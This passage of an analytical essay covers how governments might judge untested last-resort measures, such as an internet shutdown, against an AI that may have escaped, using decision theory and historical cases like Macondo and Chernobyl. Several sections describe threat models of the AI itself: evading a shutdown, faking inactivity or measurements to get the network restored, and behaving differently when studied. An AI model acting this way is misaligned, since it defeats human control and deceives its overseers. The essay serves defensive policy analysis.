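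The players found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Once they knew the attacker was an AI, they discussed much harsher measures, up to an electromagnetic pulse. In every run, they doubted whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown.

The US government might respond differently from the players in the game. About two thirds of them were analysts rather than current or former officials, and the second turn settled a question that a real government might never settle.

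The exercise also shows that the running example is too simple, because it assumes that waiting does no harm if the threat is "not real". That is true of a false alarm, but if the attack is real and comes from a foreign state, waiting could do great harm, and the full measure would be aimed at the wrong target. Advisers should therefore give a separate probability for each possible cause before working out how much of the total belongs to an escaped AI.

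### Breaking the remedy into its assumptions

A measure that nobody has used has no success rate, although the record of other remedies that were new when first tried can provide a rough starting point. Advisers can list everything that would have to go right and estimate the probability of each part. For an internet shutdown, officials would have to give the order in time, network operators would have to obey it, the cuts would have to reach every connection that the AI could use, and the AI would have to be unable to do serious harm without those connections. If each of these is 70% likely and they are independent, the plan has only a 24% chance of working (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), even though each step is likely to succeed. To reach the running example's estimate of *e* = 0.5, each step would need a probability of about 84%.

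Nuclear engineers do this more formally. They use fault trees to work backward from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and event trees to work forward from an event such as a loss of coolant, putting a probability on each branch. AI researchers have developed detailed scenarios but have few methods for assigning probabilities to them, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

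The 24% could easily be wrong. It is too high if the advisers have forgotten a step, and too low if they have overlooked a second way for the measure to succeed. The assumption that the steps are independent matters even more. With the same four estimates, the chance that every step works could be anywhere from zero, if success at one step tends to come with failure at another, to 70%, if the steps always succeed or fail together. Advisers can deal with this by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have worked. For example, they would ask how likely the cuts are to reach every connection if the operators have obeyed the order.

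Listing the steps also shows which ones people can test. In a drill, a government can find out how quickly network operators respond to an order. Engineers can cut the known connections to one region and check whether any traffic still gets through. But even after 20 drills without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

If testing made the first three steps practically certain, efficacy would rise from 0.24 to 0.7. It could go no higher, because the fourth step depends on whether the AI could do serious harm without its connections, and nobody can test that on an AI that has really escaped. A plan's least testable assumption therefore limits how much confidence testing can provide. Drills on single parts can also miss problems that appear only when everything happens at once. An engineer restoring one region after a drill can phone colleagues elsewhere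 for help, but in a global shutdown those colleagues would be cut off too.

Nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, so researchers use simulations. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses contained scenarios, including one type in which several AI systems cooperate to get around restrictions. It is hard to know how far such results apply outside the simulation. Abbasi and colleagues found that results sometimes do not carry over even from one benchmark to another. One of their detectors was nearly perfect when they trained and tested it on the same collection of agent records, but did no better than chance on that collection when they trained it on a different one. A separate monitor that they had not trained on either collection did much better, so the failure is not inevitable. But a remedy that has worked against only one simulated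 AI deserves little credit until it has worked against others that its designers had not seen.

### Asking experts for the rest

Advisers have to rely on judgment for the parts that nobody can test. In an ordinary meeting, the most senior or most confident person may sway everyone else. Structured expert elicitation procedures collect estimates in ways that reduce such problems. One of these, the Delphi method, uses repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction among experts (*Scalable Delphi*, 2026).

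AI researchers have adopted a modified version called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert first studies the whole risk model and gives independent estimates with written reasons. The organizers then point out where the estimates differ most, and the group discusses why. Each expert then makes a second estimate, without having to agree with the others, and the organizers combine these into the final result.

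*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a study of this kind with nine cybersecurity experts. To reduce overconfidence, the experts gave the lowest and highest values they found plausible as well as a best guess. A single model of ransomware attacks required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. A government could not start such an exercise during an emergency, so it would have to collect most of the estimates beforehand and then update only a few.

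It could also check how good its experts are. In the Classical Model, experts give ranges as answers to calibration questions from their own field, and the organizers can find out the true answers. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* describes how experts get more weight if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as it should and the ranges are narrow enough to be informative.

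Some experts can be much better calibrated than others. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 calibration questions, and only two were well calibrated. Both were surgical residents (doctors still in training), and together they received 93% of the weight. This weighting lowered the estimated risk of death within 30 days for every type of patient, from a range of 21% to 63% under equal weighting to a range of 12% to 51%. A government that picked its experts by rank might have left out both residents. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, which defends the method's use for sea-level rise, cites a comparison across 62 elicitation studies in favor of weighting experts by performance.

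*Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* applies the Classical Model to treatment for obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury. Estimating how well a treatment works is similar to estimating *e*, but doctors can observe what happens to their patients, while no expert has seen anyone stop an AI system that had spread around the world. The calibration questions would therefore have to cover related matters, such as how long networks take to recover from an outage, and an expert who answers those well may still be wrong about the AI. Ziosi and colleagues write that the limitations of expert elicitation for advanced AI have not been studied enough.

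Combining the answers can also lose information. If half the experts put *e* at 0.9 and half put it at 0.1, the average is 0.5, which none of them believes. The experts may not actually disagree, because some could be thinking of a fairly weak AI system and others of a very capable one.

### When a stronger threat means a weaker remedy

Unlike a flood, a capable AI system might plan its way around the measures meant to stop it, including a shutdown. The systems that would do the most damage are therefore likely to be the hardest to stop. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that stopping the July 2026 escape was no assurance that people could control more capable agents. The panel left open whether today's safeguards would work once agents could understand them and plan around them.

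The running example can include this link without any change to its averages. Suppose that half of the AI systems that might have escaped are weak and half are strong:

| | Weak system | Strong system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if nobody stops it | 400 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the full measure stops it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss that the full measure prevents | 360 | 160 | 260 |

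If the threat is real, the full measure would prevent a loss of 260 on average. Multiplying the averages in the first two rows (1,000 × 0.5) gives 500, which is too high because the measure usually fails when the potential loss is large.

This changes how sure the government has to be before it acts. The full measure causes a loss of 200 whatever happens, so it is better than waiting only if *p* times the prevented loss is more than 200. This means *p* has to be above 0.4 if the prevented loss is 500, and above 0.77 if it is 260. After the second report, when *p* is 0.8, the adviser who used the averages would calculate an expected benefit of 400 against a loss of 200 and consider the case overwhelming. The correct expected benefit would be 208, barely more than the loss.

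New evidence can make the threat look worse and the full measure look less worthwhile at the same time. Suppose the AI breaks through defenses that would probably have stopped a weak system, and the advisers conclude that it is 80% likely to be a strong one. The expected loss from an unstopped threat rises from 1,000 to 1,360, but the loss that the full measure would prevent falls from 260 to 200. Even if the advisers were certain that the threat was real, the measure would then only break even, and at any lower *p* waiting would be better. An official who moves closer to the last resort after every alarming discovery could therefore be making a mistake.

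The link could also run the other way. Perhaps the strongest systems need so much specialized hardware that the authorities could find them easily. If the two efficacies in the table were swapped, the full measure would prevent an expected loss of 740 against a real threat, and a *p* of 0.27 would be enough. Strong systems may also be better at avoiding detection, so an alarm might usually indicate a weak system, which the measure can stop. For a shutdown meant to contain an AI that has already spread, the unfavorable link seems more plausible, since a more capable system would have more ways to keep running. Advisers should still argue the case for each measure separately, and estimate the loss and the efficacy for each type of system before averaging them.

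### Signs of a bad estimate

A decision-maker who cannot check the calculations can still spot warning signs, such as a precise figure with no range. Ziosi and colleagues note that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. An adviser who puts *e* at 0.43 should be able to explain what would make it 0.2 instead. If the adviser cannot, there is no good basis for giving the figure to two decimal places.

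Another bad sign is a sudden jump in the estimated risk after a dramatic event. Experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). Some increase may be justified, because an escape like the one in July 2026 is real evidence, but the adviser should be able to say which step toward a catastrophe it made more likely, and by roughly how much. It is also a bad sign if the only estimate of *e* comes from the people who designed the measure, or if the estimate of *p* comes from an agency that would get into trouble for missing an escape but not for a false alarm.

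A well-written report is weak evidence that anyone understands its contents. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that time pressure reduces scrutiny and that AI-generated documents can look coherent even when nobody understands them. They propose that decision-makers record what they do not understand and whether it matters. Decision-makers would also have to show that they can explain the argument for their decision, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The researchers worked through the method on two scenarios but do not yet know whether its tests measure understanding in practice.

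The full procedure would take too long in an emergency, but a decision-maker could still ask for a prediction. For example, an adviser who recommends an internet shutdown should be able to describe what people would see in the first hour if the shutdown was working, and what they would see if it was failing. An adviser who can't do this probably has no good basis for the estimate of *e* either.

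## What happened when untested remedies were used

Four cases of untried remedies used in emergencies are recorded well enough to compare what the people in charge expected with what happened: a blown-out oil well, a vaccination campaign against a flu that never spread, the first Ebola drugs, and the emergency shutdown at Chernobyl.

These decisions should be judged by what people knew when they decided and what they could have found out in the time they had, rather than by how they turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles. The students rated the same decision as worse when it ended badly, even though the decision-maker had known the same things. In the running example, with *p* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.5, the full measure has a 15% chance of stopping a real threat. If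 a government uses it and it does stop one, the choice was no wiser than if the measure had failed.

### The Macondo oil well, 2010

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out under 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. BP expected to take about 100 days to drill a relief well that would meet the first one deep underground. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reports that experts regarded a relief well as the only accepted solution with a high chance of success. BP had no tested way to stop the oil sooner, so it developed several untested ones at the same time.

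In early May BP tried to lower a 98-ton steel dome over the main leak. It had rated the chance of success "Medium/High" in a presentation to the government, though one of its executives later put the chance at 50% at best, and outside experts said the industry had expected the attempt to fail. Gas and seawater formed an icy slush that clogged the dome and made it float.

BP's next big attempt was the "top kill", in which engineers pump heavy drilling mud into the top of a well fast enough to force the oil back down. Before the attempt, BP's chief executive publicly gave it a 60 to 70% chance of success. The other available estimates are recollections that people who worked on it gave after it had failed. A BP vice president remembered most of those involved saying 70%, a government employee remembered thinking the chance was below 50%, and a contractor remembered a "tiny" chance.

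BP tried the top kill three times between May 26 and 28, pumping up to 80 barrels of mud a minute, before giving up. An operation with a 70% chance of success should still fail three times in ten, so the failure alone doesn't prove the 70% estimate wrong. The flow of oil is better evidence. BP's modeling suggested that the top kill was unlikely to work if more than about 15,000 barrels a day were coming out, and the official estimate was 5,000. But on the day the operation began, a senior official told a BP engineer that a new estimate was about to put the lower bound at 12,000 to 25,000. Anyone who was 70% confident in the top kill should have been about as confident that the flow was under the limit, unless they expected the "junk shot" of rubber and golf balls to reduce it. By then there was little basis for such confidence, and the government later put the flow at about 60,000 barrels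 a day.

Trying the top kill was still reasonable, since oil was pouring out and the relief well was months away. The mistake was spending so little on measuring the flow first. The official who had passed on the new estimate thought that a fraction of the top kill's budget would have paid for a better figure and pointed BP toward methods more likely to work. The failure also delayed the use of a tight cap. BP suspected that the mud had escaped through damaged parts of the well, in which case sealing the well from above could force oil out sideways through the rock. BP and the government therefore shelved the cap until July, when they tried one and found no sign of such a leak. After the top kill, a BP executive declined to give odds for the next attempt, according to Scientific American's *“Top kill” fails to stop flow of oil in Gulf of Mexico*.

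The July attempt used a capping stack, a set of valves that engineers bolted to the top of the well. BP rehearsed the whole installation on land. The dangerous part was closing the valves, because oil might break through the rock to the sea floor, where almost nobody could contain it. In the worst case, the Gulf could receive a large part of a reservoir of 110 million barrels. Hickman, Hsieh and colleagues (2012), in *Scientific basis for safely shutting in the Macondo Well*, describe how government and BP scientists turned the closing into a test with a time limit. The pressure at the top of the well would show whether oil was escaping below, and both sides agreed beforehand what each reading would mean:

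- If the pressure leveled off below 6,000 pounds per square inch, the well was probably leaking badly, and BP had to reopen it within six hours.
- Between 6,000 and 7,500, there might be a slow leak, or the reservoir might just be emptier than expected. The well could stay shut for 24 hours while the scientists worked out which.
- Above 7,500, the well was probably sound, and the test could run for at least 48 hours.

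The scientists also had a margin of safety. They calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak before oil reached the sea floor, and the government allowed for only 20,000.

About two hours before the test was due to start, Exxon and Shell raised new concerns, and the government took another day to check them. Up to about 55,000 more barrels flowed into the Gulf that day, minus whatever the surface ships collected. Losing even a tenth of the reservoir would have been 200 times worse than that day's spill, so the delay was worthwhile if the extra checks reduced the chance of such a loss by more than half a percentage point.

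BP shut the well on July 15, and the pressure reached about 6,600 psi, in the uncertain middle range. One scientist's model indicated a leak of about 3,500 barrels a day. Within an hour and a half, the government's science advisers agreed that BP should reopen the well, and nobody at their meeting seems to have argued against it. A Coast Guard admiral then reminded the officials in charge that they had foreseen such a reading and agreed to keep the well shut for 24 hours if it occurred. Overnight Paul Hsieh, a government scientist in California, built a new model from a cell phone picture of the pressure curve and found that a depleted reservoir could explain the reading without a leak. The next morning the officials kept the well shut, and they reviewed the decision every six hours.

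That was a good decision given what they knew. At 3,500 barrels a day, a leak would have taken nearly six days to reach even the cautious limit of 20,000 barrels. The advisers had a serious counterargument that the instruments might have missed a leak and that the estimate of its size came from an uncertain model. But one more night was a small risk by the standards everyone had accepted before the test, when they were under less pressure.

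The pressure later rose more slowly than the model predicted, which revived the fear of a leak, according to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *Uncharted Waters*. The scientists had assumed that the reservoir was square, but Hickman and colleagues found that a long, narrow channel fitted the readings better. Seismic surveys found no leak, though they could not have detected one smaller than about 1,300 barrels a day. In August BP filled the well with mud and cement. McNutt, Chu and colleagues (2012) write in *Applications of science and engineering to quantify and control the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* that scientific advice gave the government confidence in each step. Several of them gave that advice or acted on it, so they are not neutral judges.

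An emergency shutdown of networks could have similar limits. Before starting, officials could agree which measurements would lead them to restore the connections, which would lead them to continue the shutdown, and how long they would wait if the results were unclear. At Macondo, the category for unclear results was the most useful. Without it, officials would have had to argue about an ambiguous reading while oil was possibly spreading through the rock.

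### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In February 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests indicated that it had spread from person to person among more than 200 of them. The best-known history of the vaccination program that followed is *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), published by the US health department. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives the view of two insiders. David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC) and lost his job soon after the program collapsed.

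In March the government's vaccine advisers concluded that a pandemic was a possibility, which could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance. Sencer and Millar call the risks difficult or impossible to quantify. The advisers had good reason for concern, because people under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. For once there also seemed to be enough time to make a vaccine before the next flu season, but the advisers had to hurry, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilized eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters.

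In 1976, one adviser wanted the government to make swine flu vaccine and store it until the virus spread. Manufacturers could then have started production before the roosters needed to fertilize eggs for the vaccine were slaughtered, and no one would have been injected in the meantime. The CDC's proposal to the health secretary left out stockpiling and gave four other options: leave matters to the market, vaccinate the whole population with the states' help, buy vaccine only for groups such as soldiers and people on Medicare, or run an entirely federal program. President Gerald Ford chose to vaccinate everyone.

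The program vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. The epidemic never came, and doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government stopped the program on December 16. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives the usual estimate that vaccination in 1976 multiplied the risk of the syndrome by 7.6 and caused about ten extra cases per million people vaccinated, or about 450 in total. Between 3 and 10% of patients with the syndrome die, so the vaccine may have killed about 14 to 45 people.

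Field trials could hardly have revealed this risk beforehand. At ten extra cases per million people vaccinated, a trial of 10,000 people would have only about a one in ten chance of producing an extra case, and nobody could distinguish that case from those that occur anyway. Sencer and Millar conclude that such reactions come to light only when very large numbers of people receive a vaccine. A last resort that people have tried only on a small scale could also have rare harms that come to light only when it is used widely.

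Despite the program's reputation as a fiasco, a rough calculation suggests that vaccinating everyone was probably better than doing nothing, even if a pandemic was unlikely. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was only 2%, and that one would have killed 100,000 Americans, roughly the CDC's figure for the 1968 pandemic. If vaccination prevented half of those deaths, it would have saved 1,000 lives on average. Vaccinating all of the roughly 218 million Americans would have caused about 2,200 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and between 65 and 220 deaths.

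Vaccinating immediately may still have been worse than stockpiling the vaccine, which would have avoided nearly all the harm, since no epidemic came. Officials feared that the flu would spread faster than they could vaccinate. This was a reasonable fear, because at the pace they achieved, covering the whole country would have taken about 48 weeks. But they could have vaccinated the people at highest risk and stored the remaining doses. Given what they knew in March, their worst mistake was to treat producing the vaccine and using it as a single decision, when only production was urgent.

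President Ford's involvement made the program harder to change or stop. Sencer and Millar think his public role, which included photographs of his own vaccination, was a mistake for that reason and because it made people suspect political motives. In *Reflections*, a chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg consider it too obvious to need arguing that Ford should not have led the program publicly. This agreement carries some weight because the program's critics and defenders disagree about so much else.

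### Ebola drugs, 2014 to 2019

When Ebola broke out in West Africa in 2014, doctors had no proven drug for it. The most promising candidate was ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies. It had saved all 18 infected monkeys in one experiment, including some treated as late as five days after infection, but nobody had tested it in people. Doctors gave it to seven patients that year, and two of them died.

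Giving the drug was easy to defend, because Ebola often kills more than half of those infected and the treated monkeys had done very well. But the result in the seven patients was almost no evidence of whether the drug worked. If half of such patients die without any drug, two or fewer out of seven will die 23% of the time by chance. Some of the seven were also treated in American and European hospitals, where they would have had a better chance of surviving even without the drug.

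A randomized trial avoids the second problem because it assigns treatments by chance. The first randomized trial of ZMapp, PREVAIL II, started in 2015. Eight of the 36 patients who received ZMapp with standard care died, compared with 13 of the 35 who received standard care alone. This was encouraging, but the epidemic ended before the researchers had enrolled enough patients to be sure.

In the next big outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, doctors first gave four experimental drugs under an emergency protocol, as a bridge to a proper trial. *The Evolution of Medical Countermeasures for Ebola Virus Disease* describes how the trial, PALM, began only four months after officials declared the outbreak. Because of the results of PREVAIL II, the researchers used ZMapp as the standard against which they measured the others. In August 2019, after 681 patients had enrolled, the safety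 board recommended that new patients receive only the two better drugs. *Insights on Current FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies Against Ebola Virus Infection* gives the death rates after 28 days:

| Drug | All patients | Patients with a high viral load |
|---|---|---|
| ZMapp | 50% | 85% |
| Remdesivir | 53% | 85% |
| mAb114 | 35% | 70% |
| REGN-EB3 | 34% | 64% |

ZMapp, the favorite of 2014, did much worse than two of its rivals. Doctors could easily have missed this without comparing the drugs. About 67% of all known patients in the outbreak died, so if everyone in the trial had received ZMapp, a death rate of 50% might have looked like proof that it saved one patient in six, though some of the difference is most likely because trial patients had reached a treatment center alive and received good care there. A later review of the trials, *Effects of therapies for Ebola virus disease*, found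 it very uncertain whether ZMapp is any better than standard care.

The last column is relevant to how a remedy's efficacy varies with the strength of the threat. Compared with ZMapp, REGN-EB3 prevented about a third of the deaths among all patients, but only a quarter among those with a high viral load. It still saved more lives per hundred patients in the high-viral-load group (21, against 16 among all patients), because many more of them would otherwise have died. A remedy that is less effective against a stronger threat can therefore do more good, provided that its efficacy does not fall too far.

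Doctors in 2014 could have learned more from ZMapp, the experimental Ebola drug, if they had chosen who received it by lottery. There was far too little for everyone, so a lottery would have begun a fair comparison between treated and untreated patients without reducing the number treated. Such a comparison requires many patients, each treated separately. If a government shuts down the internet once, it gets a single result and has nothing to compare it with.

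### The Chernobyl shutdown, 1986

At Chernobyl, the operators had an emergency button that lowered neutron-absorbing rods into the reactor to stop the nuclear reaction. They had good reason to think that pressing it would make the reactor safer, and nobody estimated the probability that it would.

The rods had a design flaw. Most of them had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the rod moved down and the graphite pushed this water out, the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. This did little harm when only a few rods were raised, but on the night of April 26, 1986, the operators were running a test at low power and had raised nearly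 all of them.

An operator pressed the button to insert the control rods at 1:23:40 a.m. Three seconds later, alarms indicated that the power was rising dangerously fast, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. The surge destroyed the reactor. Experts still disagree about what started it, because the cooling pumps were also slowing down, which could have made the water boil. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory group, concludes that inserting the rods was "probably a decisive contributory factor" but that the cause is not certain.

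Engineers had discovered the effect in late 1983, when they started up a similar reactor in Lithuania and the Chernobyl reactor itself. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes but never made them. According to the IAEA, there was apparently a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never arise, but they did two and a half years later, in almost every detail.

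Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that operators were never told in the manuals that the emergency system could do the opposite of its job. He had an obvious interest in blaming the designers, but the IAEA's advisers also found that the operators did not understand why the position of the rods mattered so much. Given what they knew, the operators were right to press the button, but other decisions that night were wrong, such as changing the test on the spot instead of stopping when they could not reach the planned power level. The designers deserve a harsher judgment because they knew about the flaw and had years to correct it.

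The remedy worked in ordinary conditions but failed in the extreme ones where people needed it most, so its routine success was poor evidence of how it would perform as a last resort. An internet shutdown that works in a drill could similarly fail when an AI system has taken over the equipment that carries out the order.

The running example does not account for a remedy that causes the disaster. Suppose that when the threat is not real, the full measure has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 on top of its usual harm, perhaps because counter-AI software escapes control. With *p* = 0.3, this would add 35 to the measure's average loss (0.7 × 0.05 × 1,000). Advisers should ask about this risk separately, because *e* does not cover it.

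### Why these cases do not give a success rate

These cases don't show how often untested remedies work. They are included because people investigated them thoroughly, and people investigate disasters and dramatic rescues much more often than remedies that quietly failed or worked. Counting the capping stack and the better Ebola drugs as successes, and the top kill and the Chernobyl shutdown as failures, would give a success rate of 50%, but its match with the running example's first estimate of *e* is a coincidence.

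It is unclear what to count. BP tried at least half a dozen remedies at Macondo, so the well could count as one success or as several failures and a few partial successes. The swine flu vaccine was never tested in an epidemic, because the virus did not spread. The cases are useful for little beyond learning how such decisions go wrong.

Estimating how often untested remedies succeed requires a record that includes the failures, and biological pest control has one. For more than a century, people have released foreign insects to attack insect pests. They cannot fully test beforehand how an insect will do in a new place, and they usually cannot recall it once it is established. *Trends in the classical biological control of insect pests by insects* (Cock, Murphy and colleagues, 2016) counted 6,158 such introductions up to 2010. The insects established themselves in about a third of all introductions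 (2,007) and satisfactory control of the pest followed in about 10% of all introductions (620).

The success rate is higher for people who can keep trying. The introductions targeted 588 kinds of pest, and at least one introduction succeeded against 172 of them, or 29%. A program that releases one species after another can thus do much better than any single release, but a government that can try only once has to rely on the lower rate for single releases.

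This list is missing some outcomes, and the attempts are not independent, because countries often copy releases that worked elsewhere. Copying should raise the success rate, so the rate may be lower for a species that has never been released before. The 10% is not an estimate of *e* for an AI emergency, because such an emergency has little in common with using beetles to control scale insects. At most, it is a starting point for advisers to adjust and a reason to be suspicious of anyone who starts at 70%. If *e* were 0.1, the full measure would prevent an average loss of at most 100, half the harm it causes, even if the threat were certain.

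### An opponent that adapts

A capable AI system might plan how to resist a remedy. Viruses and insects can evolve resistance but do not plan, and an oil well does not respond to attempts to close it. This difference affects some of the lessons more than others.

Officials would probably make the same mistakes in an AI emergency. They could be too confident in a remedy because they had not measured the threat, as at Macondo, or could leave the best alternative off their list of options, as in 1976. They could also ignore a known defect because it seemed unlikely to matter. These errors do not depend on the kind of threat, and an opponent that deceives people would make most of them worse.

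Repeated attempts are much less useful against an opponent that learns. BP's failed attempts didn't make the well harder to seal, except perhaps by wearing down its equipment. Suppose a government has five different remedies against an AI, each with a 30% chance of working. If the chances are independent and stay the same, there is an 83% chance that at least one will work. If the AI learns enough from each failure to halve the chances of all the remaining remedies, the figure falls to 48%. The order then matters a lot, because trying a weak measure early could make a later one less likely to work.

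Limits agreed beforehand would also need more care, because an AI that knew what would persuade officials to restore the network could stop all visible activity until they did. The oil at Macondo could not deliberately produce a misleading pressure reading. Officials would again need measurements that the AI could not falsify, and would probably have to keep some of the limits secret. Trials would also be a poorer guide than PALM was, because an AI model, unlike a virus, might behave differently when it is being studied.

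## Expected value, and when to wait before acting

The usual way to choose between uncertain options is to work out the expected loss of each and pick the lowest. An expected loss is the average of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. In the running example:

- Waiting costs 1,000 if the threat is real and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 1,000*p*.
- The partial measure costs 20 whatever happens, and a real threat still has an 80% chance of doing its damage. The expected loss is 20 + 800*p*.
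- The full measure costs 200 whatever happens and fails against a real threat with probability 1 − *e*. The expected loss is 200 + 1,000*p*(1 − *e*).

| Option | First estimates (*p* = 0.3, *e* = 0.5) | After the second report (*p* = 0.8, *e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 300 | 800 |
| Partial measure | 260 | 660 |
| Full measure | 350 | 600 |

Under the first estimates, the partial measure is best. The full measure is worse than doing nothing, because it costs 200 to prevent an expected loss of 150. After the second report, the full measure is best.

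### Break-even values

These results are only as good as the estimates of *p* and *e*, which informed people could put almost anywhere. Break-even values, at which two options are equally good, make the results more useful. Advisers who know the break-even value only have to judge whether the truth is above or below it. Comparing the expected losses in pairs gives three conditions:

- The partial measure beats waiting when *p* > 0.1. It costs 20 and prevents an expected loss of 200*p*.
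- The full measure beats waiting when *pe* > 0.2. It costs 200 and prevents an expected loss of 1,000*pe*.
- The full measure beats the partial one when *p*(*e* − 0.2) > 0.18. It costs 180 more, and its chance of stopping a real threat is higher by *e* − 0.2.

If *e* is 0.5, the full measure is the best option whenever *p* is above 0.6. An adviser who puts *p* at 0.65 and another who puts it at 0.95 would therefore recommend the same thing, and they have no need to settle their disagreement during an emergency. If *e* is the bigger unknown, the advisers can turn the conditions around and ask how effective the full measure would have to be:

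| *p* | *e* needed to beat waiting | *e* needed to beat the partial measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

This rules out the full measure over much of the defensible range. It cannot be the best option if *p* is below about 0.26, even with *e* at its highest defensible value of 0.9, or if *e* is below 0.4, even with *p* at 0.9. An adviser who recommends it at *p* = 0.3 has to argue that an untested remedy has at least an 80% chance of working. BP's chief executive gave the top kill a lower chance than that, and it failed.

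The losses have break-even values too. After the second report, the full measure is the best option only if the harm it causes is below 260. The estimate is 200. The recommendation would also change if the loss from an unstopped threat were below 750 instead of 1,000.

The same could happen if the full measure works less well against stronger threats. In the earlier example, it usually fails against the most dangerous AI systems, so it prevents an average loss of 260 instead of 500. Its expected loss after the second report would then be 792. The partial measure would be the best option, with an expected loss of 660, provided that it works equally well against weak and strong systems.

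When the plausible range extends well to both sides of a break-even value, that value cannot determine the decision, but it can still help identify which disagreements to work on. If *e* is about 0.5, whether *p* is 0.1 or 0.05 hardly matters, but evidence that could raise *e* to 0.7 matters a great deal.

### Using averages for a choice made only once

Unlike an insurer, a government that uses a last resort once gets only one result, and none of the possible results is the "expected" 600.

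Defenders of expected value can reply that a government faces many different emergencies over the decades, and that choosing the option with the lowest expected loss each time should serve it well overall. This is a good argument about ordinary emergencies, but not about Knight's exception, a decision that puts everything at stake.

A better defense, which Heal and Millner explain, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage and does not depend on repetition. In 1954 Savage listed conditions that a reasonable person's preferences should meet. One, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options lead to the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet all the conditions chooses as if they had assigned a probability to every possibility and a value to every outcome, then picked the option with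 the highest average value. On this view it does not matter that nobody has measured *p*, because a consistent decision-maker has some value of *p* in mind, and it is better to state it openly.

Critics of this defense start with choices that many people make and do not regret. Offered a bet on a fair coin or on a coin with an unknown bias, they prefer the fair coin, whether the bet is on heads or tails. No single probability can explain both preferences. Anyone who thinks the unknown coin is less likely than the fair one to land on heads must think it more likely to land on tails. Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the best-known choices of this kind in 1961, thought such a preference could be reasonable, but many economists consider it a mistake. Heal and Millner think reasonable people can disagree about this, and that policy analysis should give some weight to both views.

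Even if a dislike of unknown odds is reasonable, it doesn't clearly favor any option in the running example. It counts against both the full measure, because nobody knows *e*, and waiting, because the result depends entirely on *p*, which nobody knows either.

Savage thought the method suited only "small worlds", in which people can think through the consequences of each choice beforehand. An outcome nobody has thought of gets no weight in the average. Heal and Millner mention that climate change could disrupt the Atlantic currents that include the Gulf Stream, a possibility scientists did not recognize until the 1990s. An economist calculating an expected loss before then would have left it out, however carefully they chose the other probabilities.

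False precision is a more practical danger. Savage's argument justifies using a guess but does not make it more accurate. If analysts report a range of estimates alongside the break-even value, officials can see how uncertain the guess is and whether that uncertainty affects the choice.

A plain average also treats a loss of 1,000 as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 100. A government might consider it much worse than that, because society recovers more easily from small disasters than from large ones. Savage's method allows for this by averaging the value people place on each outcome, which need not be proportional to its size. Suppose officials square the losses, so that 1,000 counts as a hundred times as bad as 100. At the first estimates, the partial and full measures are then exactly tied. If officials cube the losses, the partial measure is the best option after both reports, because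 the loss of 1,200 that would occur if the full measure failed now dominates the comparison. Giving more weight to large losses therefore does not always favor the more drastic measure.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Maximizing expected value can also lead to extreme decisions when a possible loss is large enough. If an unstopped threat would cause a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, perhaps because it would kill everyone, the full measure with *e* = 0.5 has a higher expected value than waiting whenever *p* is above one in 2,500. A government that followed this rule might shut down the internet over a threat its own advisers thought was almost certainly not real.

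The remedy might also have a tiny chance of causing a vast loss. An electromagnetic pulse could start a nuclear war, for example. If the full measure had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000, its expected loss would rise from 200 to 1,200, and *p* would have to be six times as high to justify it. The choice would then depend mainly on the ratio between two tiny probabilities, and nobody can estimate either one well.

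Some people would ignore every probability below an arbitrary cutoff, such as one in 10,000. Advisers could then push almost any danger below the cutoff by splitting the danger into many narrow scenarios.

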